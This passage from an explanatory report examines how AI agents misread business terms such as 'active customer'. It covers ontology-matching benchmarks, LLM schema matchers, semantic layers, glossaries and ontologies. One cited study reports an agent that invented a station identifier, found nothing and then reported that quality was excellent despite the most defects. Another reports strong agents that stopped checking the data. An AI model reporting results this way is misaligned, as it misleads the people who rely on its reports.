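One long-running test matches an ontology of human anatomy to one of mouse anatomy. A baseline program that accepts only identical names had a precision of 0.997 and an F1 of 0.77, and the best system, Matcha, had an F1 of 0.94. In another test, which uses seven ontologies about organising academic conferences, the same kind of baseline had a precision of 0.76, so about a quarter of the pairs with identical names weren't in the reference set of matches. The best F1 was 0.65. One plausible reason for the difference is that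 anatomists largely share a vocabulary, while each conference's organisers decide what counts as a submission or a committee member. Company terms are probably more like the conference terms.

The confidence scores were often of little use. Five of the seven systems on the conference test gave every correspondence a confidence of 1. In a test on ontologies about recycling and reuse, the correspondences in which Matcha had the highest confidence were all wrong.

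Systems did much worse when the relation could be something other than equivalence. The 2025 campaign introduced a track for this, partly based on the catalogues that industries use to classify products. The best F1 was 44% for a pair of catalogues where 64% of the correspondences were equivalences, but only 0.21% for a pair where 96% were overlaps. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues think the scarcity of true equivalences probably explains the low scores. They also used a measure that gives credit for partly correct relations, but no system averaged as much as 13% on the product catalogues.

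Many business definitions also need a more complex correspondence than a link between two elements. In one conference ontology "accepted paper" is a single concept, while in another it is a paper whose decision is an acceptance. Finance's "active customer" might correspond to an account with a paid invoice this month, so no single column would match it. In 2025 only one system, Matcha, attempted the hand-checked version of the task of finding complex correspondences, and none of those it produced was correct.

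Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues conclude that existing methods have reached a plateau on the standard matching tests.

### What a reference mapping assumes

An F1 score measures agreement with whoever compiled the reference. Experts curated the reference by hand in some OAEI tests, while in others the organisers extracted it from existing medical vocabularies or from links between fan-written wikis. One version of the reference for the conference test scores each correspondence by the share of people who agreed with it, while the other versions treat each one as either right or wrong.

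They also treat it as right or wrong for every purpose. A reference mapping that listed the two "active" columns as equivalent would be good enough for emailing customers about a short outage, but not for changing prices.

F1 also weights every correspondence equally. A matcher that gets 99 of 100 columns right scores very well even if the one it gets wrong determines who gets a discount.

### Matching with language models

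Language models can do some of this matching well. Steiner and Bizer gave GPT-5.2 the column names, sample rows and a description of the target schema for datasets about video games, companies and music. It found all 67 correspondences that graduate students had found by hand. The program that matched by name had an average F1 of 0.32, and the one that matched by value had 0.19. Using GPT-5.2 to configure the entire process of combining the data cost about $10 per case study.

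But these were small single tables of public information, with no correspondences that required combining columns. They also didn't test accounting definitions. The target schema for companies has one column for revenue, while one source has a "sales_figure" and another an "annual income". Even if these columns were matched correctly, an accountant would still want to know whether "income" meant sales or profit, and whether each source counted sales gross or net.

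On a larger set of 561 matching problems, Li and Zhang's system JevNexus ranked a correct column first about 91% of the time, averaged over six groups of tests. A competing method, in which a language model generates scores for the candidates, did about as well, at 90%, but took nearly eight times as long. JevNexus asks a separate yes-or-no question about each pair of columns, so it can find that several candidates match or that none do. It then adds evidence from names and values. It compares the leading candidates side by side only if the kinds of evidence conflict and the top scores are close, which happened for under 6% of columns. Comparing them for every column lowered accuracy.

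Scores are lower where a schema relies on specialist conventions. *ConStruM* (2026) examined the task of mapping a hospital database to a standard model for medical records. According to the paper, an earlier language-model matcher reportedly chose the right element about 62% of the time, and a reconstruction with GPT-4.1 reached 61%. Newer models may do better.

In the 2025 Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) campaign, language models didn't clearly beat older methods. Agent-OM, a language-model system described in *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025), came second on the anatomy track with an F1 of 0.92 but scored 0.21 on one pair of cancer vocabularies. LogMap-LLM, which adds a language model to an older system that uses logical rules, had the best score on that pair, at 0.78.

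Identifying the relation between two concepts is still a weak point. *AgentMap* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to find the equivalent concept in another ontology or, if there is none, the closest broader concept. It first looks for an equivalent among five candidates and checks its choice against a broader and a narrower concept. If it finds none, it searches upwards through the hierarchy. These are its success rates with GPT-4.1-mini, an older model.

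| Subject of the ontologies | Equivalent concept | Closest broader concept |
|---|---|---|
| Body parts | 95.7% | 35.4% |
| Drugs | 98.1% | 37.8% |
| Diseases | 94.4% | 51.3% |
| Food | 75.3% | 17.4% |

Without the search through the hierarchy, the success rate for broader body-part concepts fell from 35.4% to 14.8%, while the rate for equivalents didn't change. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with other models of similar age usually made less difference than removing the search. The broader-concept answers are somewhat artificial, since Song and colleagues produced them by deleting the equivalent concept from the ontology and treating its parent as correct.

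Good results on public tests may also not carry over to private data, such as a company's schemas. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes an experiment by Macilenti and colleagues in which a prompting method that worked on OAEI tests lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished mapping and failed on broader and narrower concepts. Macilenti and colleagues attribute the drop to those relations and to the number of candidates. Another possible cause is that models saw some of the public answers during training.

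### Asking people to confirm matches

If matches are only candidates, someone has to check them. The OAEI tests this step with simulated users who answer questions about proposed matches and make random mistakes at a set rate. The table shows the results for one system, ALIN, on the conference ontologies.

| Simulated user | F1 | Share of "yes" answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – |
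| Never wrong | 0.79 | 100% |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 0.71 | 56% |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 0.64 | 36% |
| Wrong 30% of the time | 0.57 | 24% |

When ALIN asked a user who was right 90% of the time to check possible matches, only 56% of the user's approvals were correct, because most of the pairs didn't match. Suppose 12 of 100 proposed pairs are real matches. A user with a 10% error rate will approve about 11 of the 12 and about 9 of the other 88, so nearly half of the approvals will be mistakes. With a 20% error rate, ALIN would have done better without asking anyone.

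LogMap asked users about fewer than half as many pairs, and their errors affected it less. Its F1 was 0.69 without a user, 0.72 with a perfect user and 0.68 with one who was wrong 30% of the time. A company would do better to have people check a few doubtful matches than approve a long list.

Real mistakes are also less random than simulated ones. If someone asks ten employees whether finance and the product team mean the same thing by "active", many may say yes because the word is the same. Asking about a case that only one team would count as active would be more likely to reveal the difference.

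### Declaring the context

An organisation can have each source declare its conventions, so that a program doesn't have to guess how two sources relate. A group at MIT that included Cheng Hian Goh, Stuart Madnick and Michael Siegel developed this idea under the name context interchange. In *Context Interchange* (Goh, Bressan and colleagues, 1999), sources and users declare assumptions such as currency, scale and accounting conventions, and a program called a mediator converts between them. *Context Knowledge Representation and Reasoning in the Context Interchange System* (Bressan, Goh and colleagues, 2000) describes a system that automatically detects and reconciles conflicts between such assumptions.

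Suppose the invented software firm has a Japanese subsidiary whose database gives its quarterly revenue as 30,000. The subsidiary has declared that it reports in thousands of yen and counts sales of partners' products gross. Head office wants the revenue in single dollars, with those sales counted net. The subsidiary owes its partners ¥18 million from those sales, and a dollar is worth ¥150.

| Step | Revenue |
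|---|---|
| Figure in the database | 30,000 |
| Convert from thousands | ¥30,000,000 |
| Subtract what the partners are owed | ¥12,000,000 |
| Convert to dollars | $80,000 |

An agent that handled the scale and currency but missed the accounting convention would report $200,000, which is two and a half times too high but doesn't look wrong.

The subtraction relies on the equation that net revenue equals gross revenue minus the partners' share. Firat's MIT thesis, written under Madnick, extended context interchange to figures related by such equations.

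Declarations can also save work as the number of sources grows. If 20 sources all have different conventions, converting directly between every pair in both directions takes 380 programs. With a mediator, the firm needs 20 declarations and a general conversion rule for each kind of difference. Gannon, Madnick and colleagues (2009), in *Framework for the Analysis of the Adaptability, Extensibility, and Scalability*, examine how well this approach scales.

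Context interchange suits AI agents in one respect, because it puts the definition next to the data and doesn't depend on the agent to suspect a problem. But if a declaration is wrong, the mediator will still convert the data according to it. The mediator also can't determine whether the subsidiary controls a partner's product before selling it, which is what decides whether gross or net is correct.

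Some differences have no conversion formula. A mediator can convert yen to dollars, but it can't calculate the product team's 700 active customers from finance's 1,000, because another firm with 1,000 paying customers might have 200 or 2,000 people logging in. The mediator would have to go back to the individual accounts and apply the product team's definition.

### A shared reference

Another approach is to translate each system's terms into a common ontology. Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou (2008), in *Institutionalising ontology-based semantic integration*, give a formal condition for this. If a statement follows from a system's own rules, its translation must follow from the rules of the common ontology.

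They illustrate it with two databases of scientific publications. One has a table named "paper", which they translate as an article in a journal. The other has a concept named "Article", which they translate as a publication of any kind. Every "paper" in the first database is therefore an "Article" in the second, but not every "Article" is a "paper". The reference ontology has its own "Paper", which belongs in conference proceedings, so a matcher that relied on names would wrongly link the first database's "paper" to it.

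The condition is easy to satisfy without achieving much. Schorlemmer and Kalfoglou acknowledge that a reference ontology that merely places the two vocabularies side by side would pass. They also point out that most integration technology tacitly assumes that different communities interpret their terms in the same way. If finance and the product team both translated their own "active" as the reference ontology's "active customer", they would again appear to agree while meaning different things.

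The theory of information flow, by Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman, starts from cases rather than words. Each party sorts things into types, and a channel connects one party's things with the other's. In the software firm, the channel is the account number, which connects finance's record of a customer with the product team's. A rule such as "whatever is active for finance is active for the product team" holds if no connected pair of records breaks it. The 360 idle payers break that rule and the 60 trials break its converse, which is how the earlier test found an overlap.

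The relation therefore depends on which cases both parties have encountered. If the firm had never offered free trials, every account active for the product team would also be active for finance. The product team's meaning would appear narrower until the first trial customer logged in.

### Working out meaning through interaction

Programs that communicate can also learn each other's terms by using them. In the thesis *Semantic Alignment in the Context of Agent Interaction*, Atencia (2011) argues that a message's meaning depends partly on the interaction in which it occurs. The thesis uses information-flow theory to describe how agents can align their differing concepts step by step.

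Its running example is blackjack, in which a dealer program and a player program each have their own model of how a game proceeds. Suppose the player sends "more", which the dealer doesn't recognise. At that point, the player can only ask for a card or stop. The dealer can guess that "more" is a request for a card, deal one and see whether the game continues to a proper end. If it does, the dealer has some evidence for the guess, and if the game breaks down, the dealer can try the other meaning.

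Atencia tested the method on artificially generated interactions and on a travel-booking scenario, where he compared it with conventional matchers. He concluded that the method was better suited to cases where the interaction matters, but that the comparison needed deeper study.

The method depends on wrong guesses causing detectable errors. In the discount example they don't, because neither the database nor the email system rejects anything. An agent that treated each completed task as evidence that it had understood the term would become more confident in the wrong meaning every month. Two AI agents discussing "active customers" would have the same problem, since they could use the phrase with different meanings and never reach a message that made no sense.

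### From matching to acting

In 2001, Rahm and Bernstein described a use of matching that closely resembles what AI agents now do. A user asks for something in familiar terms, and while answering, the system must work out which parts of the database those terms refer to. The marketing agent did this when it connected "inactive" to the last-login column.

In most matching projects, however, a designer can review and correct a draft list of correspondences before any data moves. The marketing agent's correspondence existed only as a condition in a database query, and the discounts followed immediately. Rahm and Bernstein's advice to treat matches as candidates still applies, but people can reject an agent's match only if the agent states it first.

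If the agent had found that the two meanings of "inactive" overlap, it could also have taken the safer option of starting with the accounts that are inactive on both definitions and holding back the 360 on which the definitions disagree. The first group includes the lapsed customers the manager wanted to win back, along with some unused trials. A matcher that reports only "equivalent" or "no match" would not have shown the agent this overlap.

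Language models make this kind of checking more practical than it was in 2001. An agent that can query both columns can look for the exceptions itself, and at the prices Steiner and Bizer paid, a firm could afford to check far more terms than its staff could by hand. People would still have to decide which definition governs discounts. The newest OAEI tests also allow for uncertainty in a way that suits agents. In a defence and security track from OAEI (2026), one task lets the system answer that none of the candidates matches.

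Matching tests are less informative about the consequences of a mistake. The organisers freeze the ontologies before the test begins, and a wrong correspondence only lowers a score. A company's plans, products and definitions change while its agents are working, so a correct match can become wrong even if the column names stay the same. When an agent acts on a wrong match, it can also alter the data that later matches depend on. If the 20% discount persuades some idle customers to log in, the two "active" columns will agree more closely the following month, and the mistaken match will look better.

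## How can an organisation tell an agent what its terms mean?

Suppose the invented software firm wants its marketing agent to use finance's definition of an active customer next time. The firm can supply that definition in five main ways, which it can combine.

| Channel | How the meaning reaches the agent | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary in the prompt | The agent receives every definition before it starts | Writing the entries, and a longer prompt for every task | The agent overlooks a definition or misapplies it |
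| Retrieval from documents | The agent searches the company's files and reads what it finds | Keeping the files current and easy to search | The agent doesn't search, or finds a draft or another team's definition |
| Executable metrics in a semantic layer | The agent picks a metric by name and software calculates it | Building and maintaining each metric | No metric covers the question, or the agent picks the wrong one |
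| Formal ontology | The agent, or a program that checks its work, uses defined concepts and their links to the data | Modelling the business in detail | The agent picks a concept that exists but is the wrong one |
| Inference from code and past queries | A program works out what each table contains from how people built and used it | Access to the code, and computing time | The agent copies a practice that nobody authorised |

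A semantic layer is a governed set of metric definitions that software executes, placed between raw data and whoever queries it. Some researchers also use the term for written descriptions of data, which software does not execute.

### "Active customer" in prose and in code

Finance could write its definition in three sentences:

> An active customer is an account that pays. A free trial is not active, even if somebody uses it. Use this definition for anything that affects prices.

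It could also write a rule in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. This one lists every account that has paid an invoice of more than zero in the last 30 days:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT account_id
FROM invoices
WHERE status = 'paid'
  AND amount > 0
  AND paid_on >= CURRENT_DATE - 30
```

The prose doesn't specify what "pays" means in practice, so the agent has to decide how recent the payment must be, whether a refunded payment counts and which table records payments. Two agents could follow the same three sentences and produce different lists.

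The SQL rule gives the same list whenever it runs on the same data on the same day, but it also classifies accounts that finance may never have considered. A customer who paid for a full year on 1 November drops off the list in December. A customer whose usage-based plan charged nothing this month is also missing, although nobody has decided whether that account is active. Someone reading the prose might notice these gaps and ask about them, but the query doesn't flag them.

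The query also doesn't include its purpose, so an agent can't tell from it that finance's definition applies to discounts but not to emails about an outage. It doesn't define "inactive" either. If the agent sent the offer to every account missing from the list, it would wrongly include unused free trials and customers who had paid for the year.

### Glossaries and lookups

A glossary is the simplest place to start. In *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, Rumiantsau and Fokeev (2026) tested three models on 99 questions about a retailer's sample database. With only the schema, the models answered 45.5% to 50.5% correctly. With about 9,000 characters of notes by an analyst, all three scored about 68%.

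The notes covered conventions that don't appear in any schema. The inventory table, for example, stores a new count of each product every day. Without the notes, models often added up the daily counts and reported about 1,000 times the real stock. "Sales" on its own meant online sales, and promotion number 1 meant "no discount". The data ended in December 2009, so a query for the last quarter before today's date returned nothing.

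Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, a company that makes a semantic layer, although they tested only written notes. One of the three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also judged the answers. Each model had one attempt and no tools, so an agent that could explore the database might have gained less from the notes. Even with the notes, nearly a third of the answers were wrong, mostly because the question was ambiguous or needed a complicated query or a calculation that the notes didn't cover, such as a percentile.

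As a glossary grows, an agent becomes more likely to miss the definition it needs. Ye (2026) examined this in *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* using DABStep, a benchmark about payment fees. Most of its hard questions depend on the convention that a fee rule with an empty field applies to every value of that field. A programmer would normally take an empty field to mean "unknown". An agent that does the same writes a valid query but gets the wrong fee.

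Ye, an independent researcher, gave some agents about 24,000 characters of documentation in the prompt and gave others tools for looking up one definition at a time. The agents with lookup tools did better on all four models. With one model, agents included every required fee condition in their queries 98% of the time with lookups, and 4% of the time with the documentation in the prompt. Looking up definitions one at a time may not account for the whole difference, because the tools also returned the fee rule as ready-made SQL, while the documentation described it in words.

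Ye deleted the text of every definition but left the tools in place, to test whether the definitions or the tools made the difference. With only the schema, the strongest model answered 37.0% of the hard questions correctly. Adding the empty tools raised its score by about 14 points, and restoring the definitions raised it by another 26, to 77.4%. For the two weakest models, the empty tools added at most five points. The definitions helped only with the subject they covered. On the 30 to 38 hard questions outside that subject, agents with lookups did no better than agents with the documentation in their prompts.

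Rumiantsau and Fokeev mention an internal test with a contrary result. An agent that used tools to search for equivalent information did no better than a model that had only the schema. They give few details, but their notes were less than half as long as Ye's documentation, so a model could more easily apply all of them at once. A firm with a page of definitions can probably put the whole page in the prompt, while one with thousands of metrics will need the agent to look definitions up.

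Ye's agents were instructed to look up definitions before writing a query. An agent that searches the company's ordinary documents only for terms that seem unclear may never look up "inactive", because its meaning seems obvious. If it does search, it might find finance's definition, the product team's definition and a draft that finance rejected, all under similar headings. The agent then needs some sign of which definition is authorised.

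### Metrics that software calculates

With a semantic layer, the agent asks for a metric such as "active_customers", perhaps broken down by month, and the software generates the SQL. The software also links the tables, so the agent can't link two of them on the wrong column.

Much of the evidence for this approach goes back to *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on 43 questions about insurance data in 13 tables. GPT-4 was right 16.7% of the time when it wrote SQL for the tables directly, and 54.2% of the time when it wrote queries for a knowledge graph, a network of facts organised by an ontology. On questions that needed more than four tables, its direct SQL was never right, while its knowledge graph queries were right more than a third of the time.

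All three researchers worked for data.world, whose software ran the knowledge graph. Their comparison also changed both what GPT-4 queried and what information it received. GPT-4 received only the schema when it queried the database directly in SQL, but for the knowledge graph it received an ontology of business concepts, which the researchers had already linked to the tables. It may have done better with the graph because it had more information, because the graph was easier to query, or both.

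dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, repeated the comparison with newer models on 11 questions from the same benchmark. Ganz and Perigaud (2026), in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, ran each question 20 times. The table shows the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

| Data | Model writes SQL | Model uses the semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original tables | 64.5% for both | 72.7% for both |
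| With three better-organised tables added | 90.0% and 84.1% | 98.2% and 100% |

On the original tables, the semantic layer answered eight of the 11 questions perfectly but couldn't answer the other three, which required links across too many tables. Adding three tables solved that problem and improved the models' own SQL by about 20 to 25 points. The semantic layer added a further 8 to 16 points. A company that can't build a semantic layer could get much of the benefit by reorganising its tables.

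Ganz and Perigaud put more weight on how the two methods fail. A semantic layer that lacks a metric returns an error, while a model writing its own SQL tends to return a plausible wrong number. That is an advantage, but they go too far in claiming that the layer never silently returns wrong data. If the firm had one metric for finance's active customers and another for the product team's, the layer would calculate either one correctly, but the agent could still request the wrong one. Even in dbt Labs' own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered only about 87% of the questions that the layer covered.

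*GROUND* (2026) similarly distinguishes rules that software enforces from decisions that depend on the model's judgement. The enforced rules held for every model on every run, but whether a model recognised that a metric had no definition and chose to ask about it depended on how capable the model was. A semantic layer can reject a request for a metric that doesn't exist, but it can't stop an agent from using a similar one that does.

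The other limitation is coverage. Ye turned the fee definitions into ready-made database views, which gave the correct answer to all 176 tasks they covered. Those tasks were about half of the hard questions, and the views didn't help with the rest. Somebody has to anticipate, build and maintain each metric.

### Ontologies

Software can use the rules in an ontology, such as one that discounts apply only to subscriptions, to check an agent's work.

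*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. When asked about defects at the bonding station, the agent searched for a station called "BOND-1". The station's real identifier was "S4", so the search returned nothing, and the agent reported that bonding quality was excellent, although the station had the most defect reports on the line that week.

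Chethan, who works for Siemens, then measured how often this happened with the model Qwen3-32B. The test had 72 questions about simulated operations in six industries, and each question required one tool call. The model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%) when the tools accepted any text as an identifier, and none when they accepted only values from the ontology.

The zero was guaranteed because the tools rejected any value that wasn't permitted. Chethan acknowledges that a plain list of permitted values would probably have removed most of the errors too, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much the ontology's richer information helps. The 43% may also be specific to the one fairly small model tested.

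Restricting an agent to valid values doesn't ensure that it picks the right one. If a question concerned station S4 and the agent chose S3, the tool would accept S3. The marketing agent's mistake would pass too, because every value it used was valid. Chethan also assumes that everyone has already agreed on the ontology, and doesn't address the case where two business units define "cycle time" differently.

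A test at the telecoms company China Unicom comes closer to everyday business questions. In *UniDataAgent*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an ontology covering 27 tables and thousands of metrics. It records each metric's definition, the matching database fields and the conditions for calculating it. Using the model DeepSeek-V4, they compared their agent with one that retrieved ordinary business documents, on 40 questions from six areas of the business. An answer counted as correct only if the result, scope, conditions and metric definition were all right.

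| What the question required | Questions | Correct with document retrieval | Correct with the ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right metric, population, period or category | 22 | 18 | 20 |
| A complete comparison of regions | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| Several metrics interpreted together | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 29 (72.5%) | 38 (95.0%) |

The questions about the right metric or scope come closest to testing for misread definitions, but they account for only two of the nine extra correct answers. Both of the ontology agent's remaining errors were in that group. The larger improvement was on questions where the retrieval agent left out provinces or combined metrics inconsistently.

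Duan and colleagues describe the questions as real enterprise questions but don't identify who wrote them or the reference answers. The system's developers ran the test. Their agent also checks units, periods and intermediate results, which may explain part of its lead.

Language models have made ontologies faster to draft. At China Unicom, building one took a few hours instead of about a week, with experts reviewing the uncertain and important parts. Chethan estimates that an ontology for each industry takes four to eight hours to write, plus one to three days of research. These figures don't include the time departments might spend arguing about a definition.

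An agent that only reads the definitions may not need the formal structure. In *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) gave models the same kind of business knowledge either as an ontology or as plain paragraphs. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.58 on average without either, 0.77 with the ontology and 0.83 with the paragraphs. The difference between the two formats wasn't statistically significant, and a language model marked the answers. Still, Tuan and Sanyal used their own ontology platform, so they had little reason to favour the paragraphs.

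The ontology even made some answers worse. On a question about the "combined ratio", a standard measure of an insurer's profitability, the model scored 0.81 with no help but 0.50 with the ontology. Tuan and Sanyal suggest that the added material displaced what the model already knew. But the plain paragraphs, drawn from the same source, raised the score to 0.93, so the ontology's format or greater length seems a more likely cause than the definition itself.

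The stronger reason to use a formal ontology is that other programs can use it too. Software can search an ontology for contradictions, such as the one between finance's and the product team's rules on free trials, and can reject an action that breaks a rule. It can't do either reliably with rules written in prose.

### Meaning in code and past queries

Large companies may have too many tables to describe by hand. OpenAI's data platform has about 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users. One user complained of spending a lot of time working out how similar tables differ, since some include logged-out users and others don't.

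Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent*, describe the agent that the company built to answer questions about this data. It draws on six layers of context:

1. **Table usage:** column names and types, which tables feed into which, and past queries that show how people usually combine them.
2. **Human annotations:** experts' descriptions of tables and columns, including business meaning and known problems.
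3. **Codex enrichment:** descriptions that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, derives from the code that produces each table.
4. **Institutional knowledge:** messages and documents from Slack, Google Docs and Notion, including the official definitions of important metrics.
5. **Memory:** corrections and discoveries from earlier conversations, which users can save for themselves or for everyone.
6. **Runtime context:** live queries that the agent runs when it has no information about a table or the information is out of date.

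A daily process combines table usage, annotations and Codex's descriptions into a searchable form. The agent retrieves only the parts that seem relevant to a question.

One lesson Xu and colleagues draw is that "meaning lives in code". A schema shows a table's columns, and past queries show how people use them, but the code that fills the table shows which records are left out and how often the table is updated. An agent that reads the code can tell, for example, whether a table covers only traffic from OpenAI's ChatGPT products. Descriptions drawn from the code also refresh automatically, so they are less likely than a handwritten glossary to go out of date.

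This would have helped the marketing agent somewhat. If a nightly program sets the product team's "active" column to "yes" for any account with a login in the last 30 days, the agent could have read the program to learn exactly what the column contains, but not that finance's definition governs discounts.

Code records what somebody computed, which may not be what the organisation authorised. An agent that had learned the meaning of "revenue" from Groupon's calculations before the 2011 restatement would have repeated the company's error. Past queries have a similar weakness. If the product team counts active customers by logins every day, and finance counts them by a different definition once a month, most of the queries an agent can learn from will use logins, whether or not that is the authorised definition.

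OpenAI's agent uses the company's documents as well as its code, because the documents contain the official metric definitions. Xu and colleagues don't say what the agent should do when the code and a document disagree. The same question applies to the agent's memory, because one user's correction can change the answers that everyone else gets. Xu and colleagues also give no accuracy figures, although OpenAI regularly compares the agent's answers with the results of handwritten queries.

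Inference can work very well when the answer is in the data. The software company Bodo took dbt Labs' 11 questions and replaced the handmade definitions with information that its own software gathered by analysing the schema. Muller-Molina (2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*. But an 11-question public benchmark doesn't test whether such software could discover a rule that only the finance department knows.

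Descriptions that a model infers from data can also make a strong agent less careful. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 write descriptions of the data for 1,514 tasks. They gave these descriptions to agents running on seven models and told the agents to check each one against the data. The effect of the descriptions depended on how the agents behaved without them.

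| Behaviour without descriptions | Models | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up early | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +4.6 |
| Often answered without looking at the data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | +3.0 |
| Investigated thoroughly | Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −0.4 |

The strongest models looked at the data less once they had a description of it. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped using tools in 73 runs where it had previously used them, and started using them in only 11. Across the three strongest models, accuracy fell from 68% to 31% in runs where they stopped looking at the data. Sourati and colleagues examined 100 answers from these models that had changed from right to wrong, and found that the description had misled the agent in only two cases, while the agent had stopped checking in 25. Costs rose for every group, by 1.1 to 1.9 times.

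A firm that gives its agent a glossary should therefore check that the agent still examines the accounts. But the descriptions in this experiment came from the data, so a strong model could often have found the same information itself. Even a thorough agent couldn't find Finance's rule on discounts this way, because the rule isn't in the data.

### A common file format

A company that writes its definitions for one product may have to rewrite them for the next. Apache Ossie, formerly Open Semantic Interchange, is an open format meant to prevent this. It joined the Apache Software Foundation's incubator for open-source projects in July 2026. According to Apache Ossie, more than 50 organisations take part, and its code contributors include the data software companies Snowflake, Salesforce, Databricks and dbt Labs.

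The format standardises how a file describes datasets, their fields, the relationships between them and the metrics that software calculates from them. *Proposed OSI Semantics* (Pugh, 2026), a draft by a Snowflake employee, would also standardise how some calculations work. Under the draft, the average order value for a region is the average over all its orders, rather than the average of its customers' averages. Two products that load the same file should then report the same number.

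They could both still report the wrong one. The sample file on Apache Ossie's home page defines "total_revenue" as the sum of the "amount" column in the orders table. For the invented firm, that sum could be $170,000, $70,000 or $25,000, depending on what the firm records in that column.

In Pugh's draft, a metric has a name, an expression, a description, notes for AI systems and a setting that makes it public or private. It has no separate fields for its owner, its approver or the date it takes effect. Finance could put these in the description, but software couldn't easily check them there.

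*the meta standard nobody asked for* (2026), a blog post, shows what can get lost when a contract is converted to Ossie. Its example is a contract for an orders table that contains an approved answer to the question "What counts as a completed order?" and a ban on joining the table with personal data without approval. Conversion drops the approved answer and the contract's status and version, and it turns the ban into ordinary instruction text, which looks the same as a suggestion. The author supports the rival Open Data Contract Standard, but the fields in Pugh's draft support the criticism. Ossie's community has begun discussing whether a file should link back to its contract.

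The format doesn't supply the definitions, even for terms that a whole industry uses. In June 2026, firms including BlackRock, AIG and S&P Global held the first meeting of a working group on financial terms. Apache Ossie's *The FSI Semantic Working Group Is Live* explains that institutions have no shared vocabulary for trades, positions and claims, so each defines them separately. The group might eventually agree on what a "position" is, but each firm would still have to decide for itself which customers count as active.

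### Will better models make these layers unnecessary?

Some of the evidence suggests that they will. Patel and colleagues found that general coding agents overtook a purpose-built data agent as models improved. The notes that gave GPT-5.6 Sol its 19-point gain contained no company definitions. In dbt Labs' tests on the original tables, models writing their own SQL improved from 32.7% in 2023 to 64.5% in 2026. The strongest models in Sourati and colleagues' experiment gained nothing from descriptions of the data.

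Ye's results show most clearly that ready-made views are becoming less important for questions they already cover. On the 176 tasks that the views answered perfectly, agents that looked up the definitions and wrote their own queries fell 39.2 points short with the weakest model but only 5.1 with the strongest. If that trend continues, companies will have less reason to program every metric in advance. On questions that required further reasoning, however, the shortfall was between 40 and 54 points and didn't shrink steadily as models improved.

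In the same experiment, the strongest model could turn a definition into a correct query nearly every time, but with only the schema it answered 37.0% of the hard questions. Greater skill at writing queries doesn't reveal that an empty field means "applies to everything", or that finance's definition governs discounts. Someone at the company made those decisions, and a model can't learn them in training unless they appear in the training data.

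Tuan and Sanyal found a pattern consistent with this. With Claude Sonnet 4, the ontology raised scores by 0.29 in Vietnamese banking and 0.28 in Vietnamese insurance, compared with an average of 0.12 in three English-language industries. They attribute the difference to the models' training data containing little about Vietnamese regulation and business practice. That data probably contains even less about a single company's private conventions.

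A better model could discover some conventions that nobody has written down for it, as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did with the committed pipeline in Eon's tests. That works only if there is evidence of the convention and it points to a single answer. At the invented firm, the data fits both definitions of "active".

Ye recommends that companies first write down what their terms mean, then build lookup tools, and program a metric in advance only if agents fail to derive it. That order makes sense for most questions, because a written definition also helps with queries nobody anticipated. For revenue in the published accounts, a company may still prefer a programmed metric however good its models become, since a 5% error rate would be unacceptable and the calculation must give the same result every time.

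## When should an agent ask what a term means?

Even when a firm records its definitions carefully, its agents will sometimes come across a term that no entry covers or that two entries define differently. An agent can then ask someone, or choose a meaning and carry on. Asking takes a person's time, while a wrong guess can lead to anything from a few minutes of rework to a loss of thousands of dollars.

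### The ask-or-assume rule

An agent should ask when:

probability of a wrong reading × cost of a wrong reading > cost of asking

This assumes that the answer removes any doubt about what the term means. Suppose the marketing agent estimates a 30% chance that it has misread "inactive", and asking the manager takes $20 worth of their time.

| Task | Cost of a wrong reading | Expected loss from guessing | Better choice |
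|---|---|---|---|
| Discount campaign | $36,000 | 0.3 × $36,000 = $10,800 | Ask |
| Internal chart | $40 to redo it | 0.3 × $40 = $12 | State the assumption and proceed |

The agent could write under the chart that "inactive" means no login in 30 days, so that a reader who meant something else can object.

Asking is worthwhile when the chance of misreading the term exceeds the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. That threshold is about 1 in 1,800 for the campaign and 1 in 2 for the chart. An agent that picks the likelier of two meanings is wrong at most half the time, so it never gains by asking about a single chart. Asking can be worthwhile if the answer applies to several charts. If the agent would make twelve charts before anyone noticed a mistake, guessing has an expected cost of $144, while asking once costs $20.

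*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of the rule, which decision theorists developed in the 1960s. The agent gives each possible meaning a probability and works out the expected result of its best action. It then works out how much better the result would be, on average, if it chose its action after hearing the answer. That improvement is the value of the question, and the agent asks the question if its value outweighs the burden of asking.

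A common alternative is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. That rule would treat the campaign and the chart alike, because the agent is 70% confident in both. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, using two models that are now old. The method did at least as well as the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

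*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague requests into three groups: asking, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of noticing. The rule helps an agent choose between asking and assuming only if the agent has noticed the ambiguity.

### An agent that sees only one meaning

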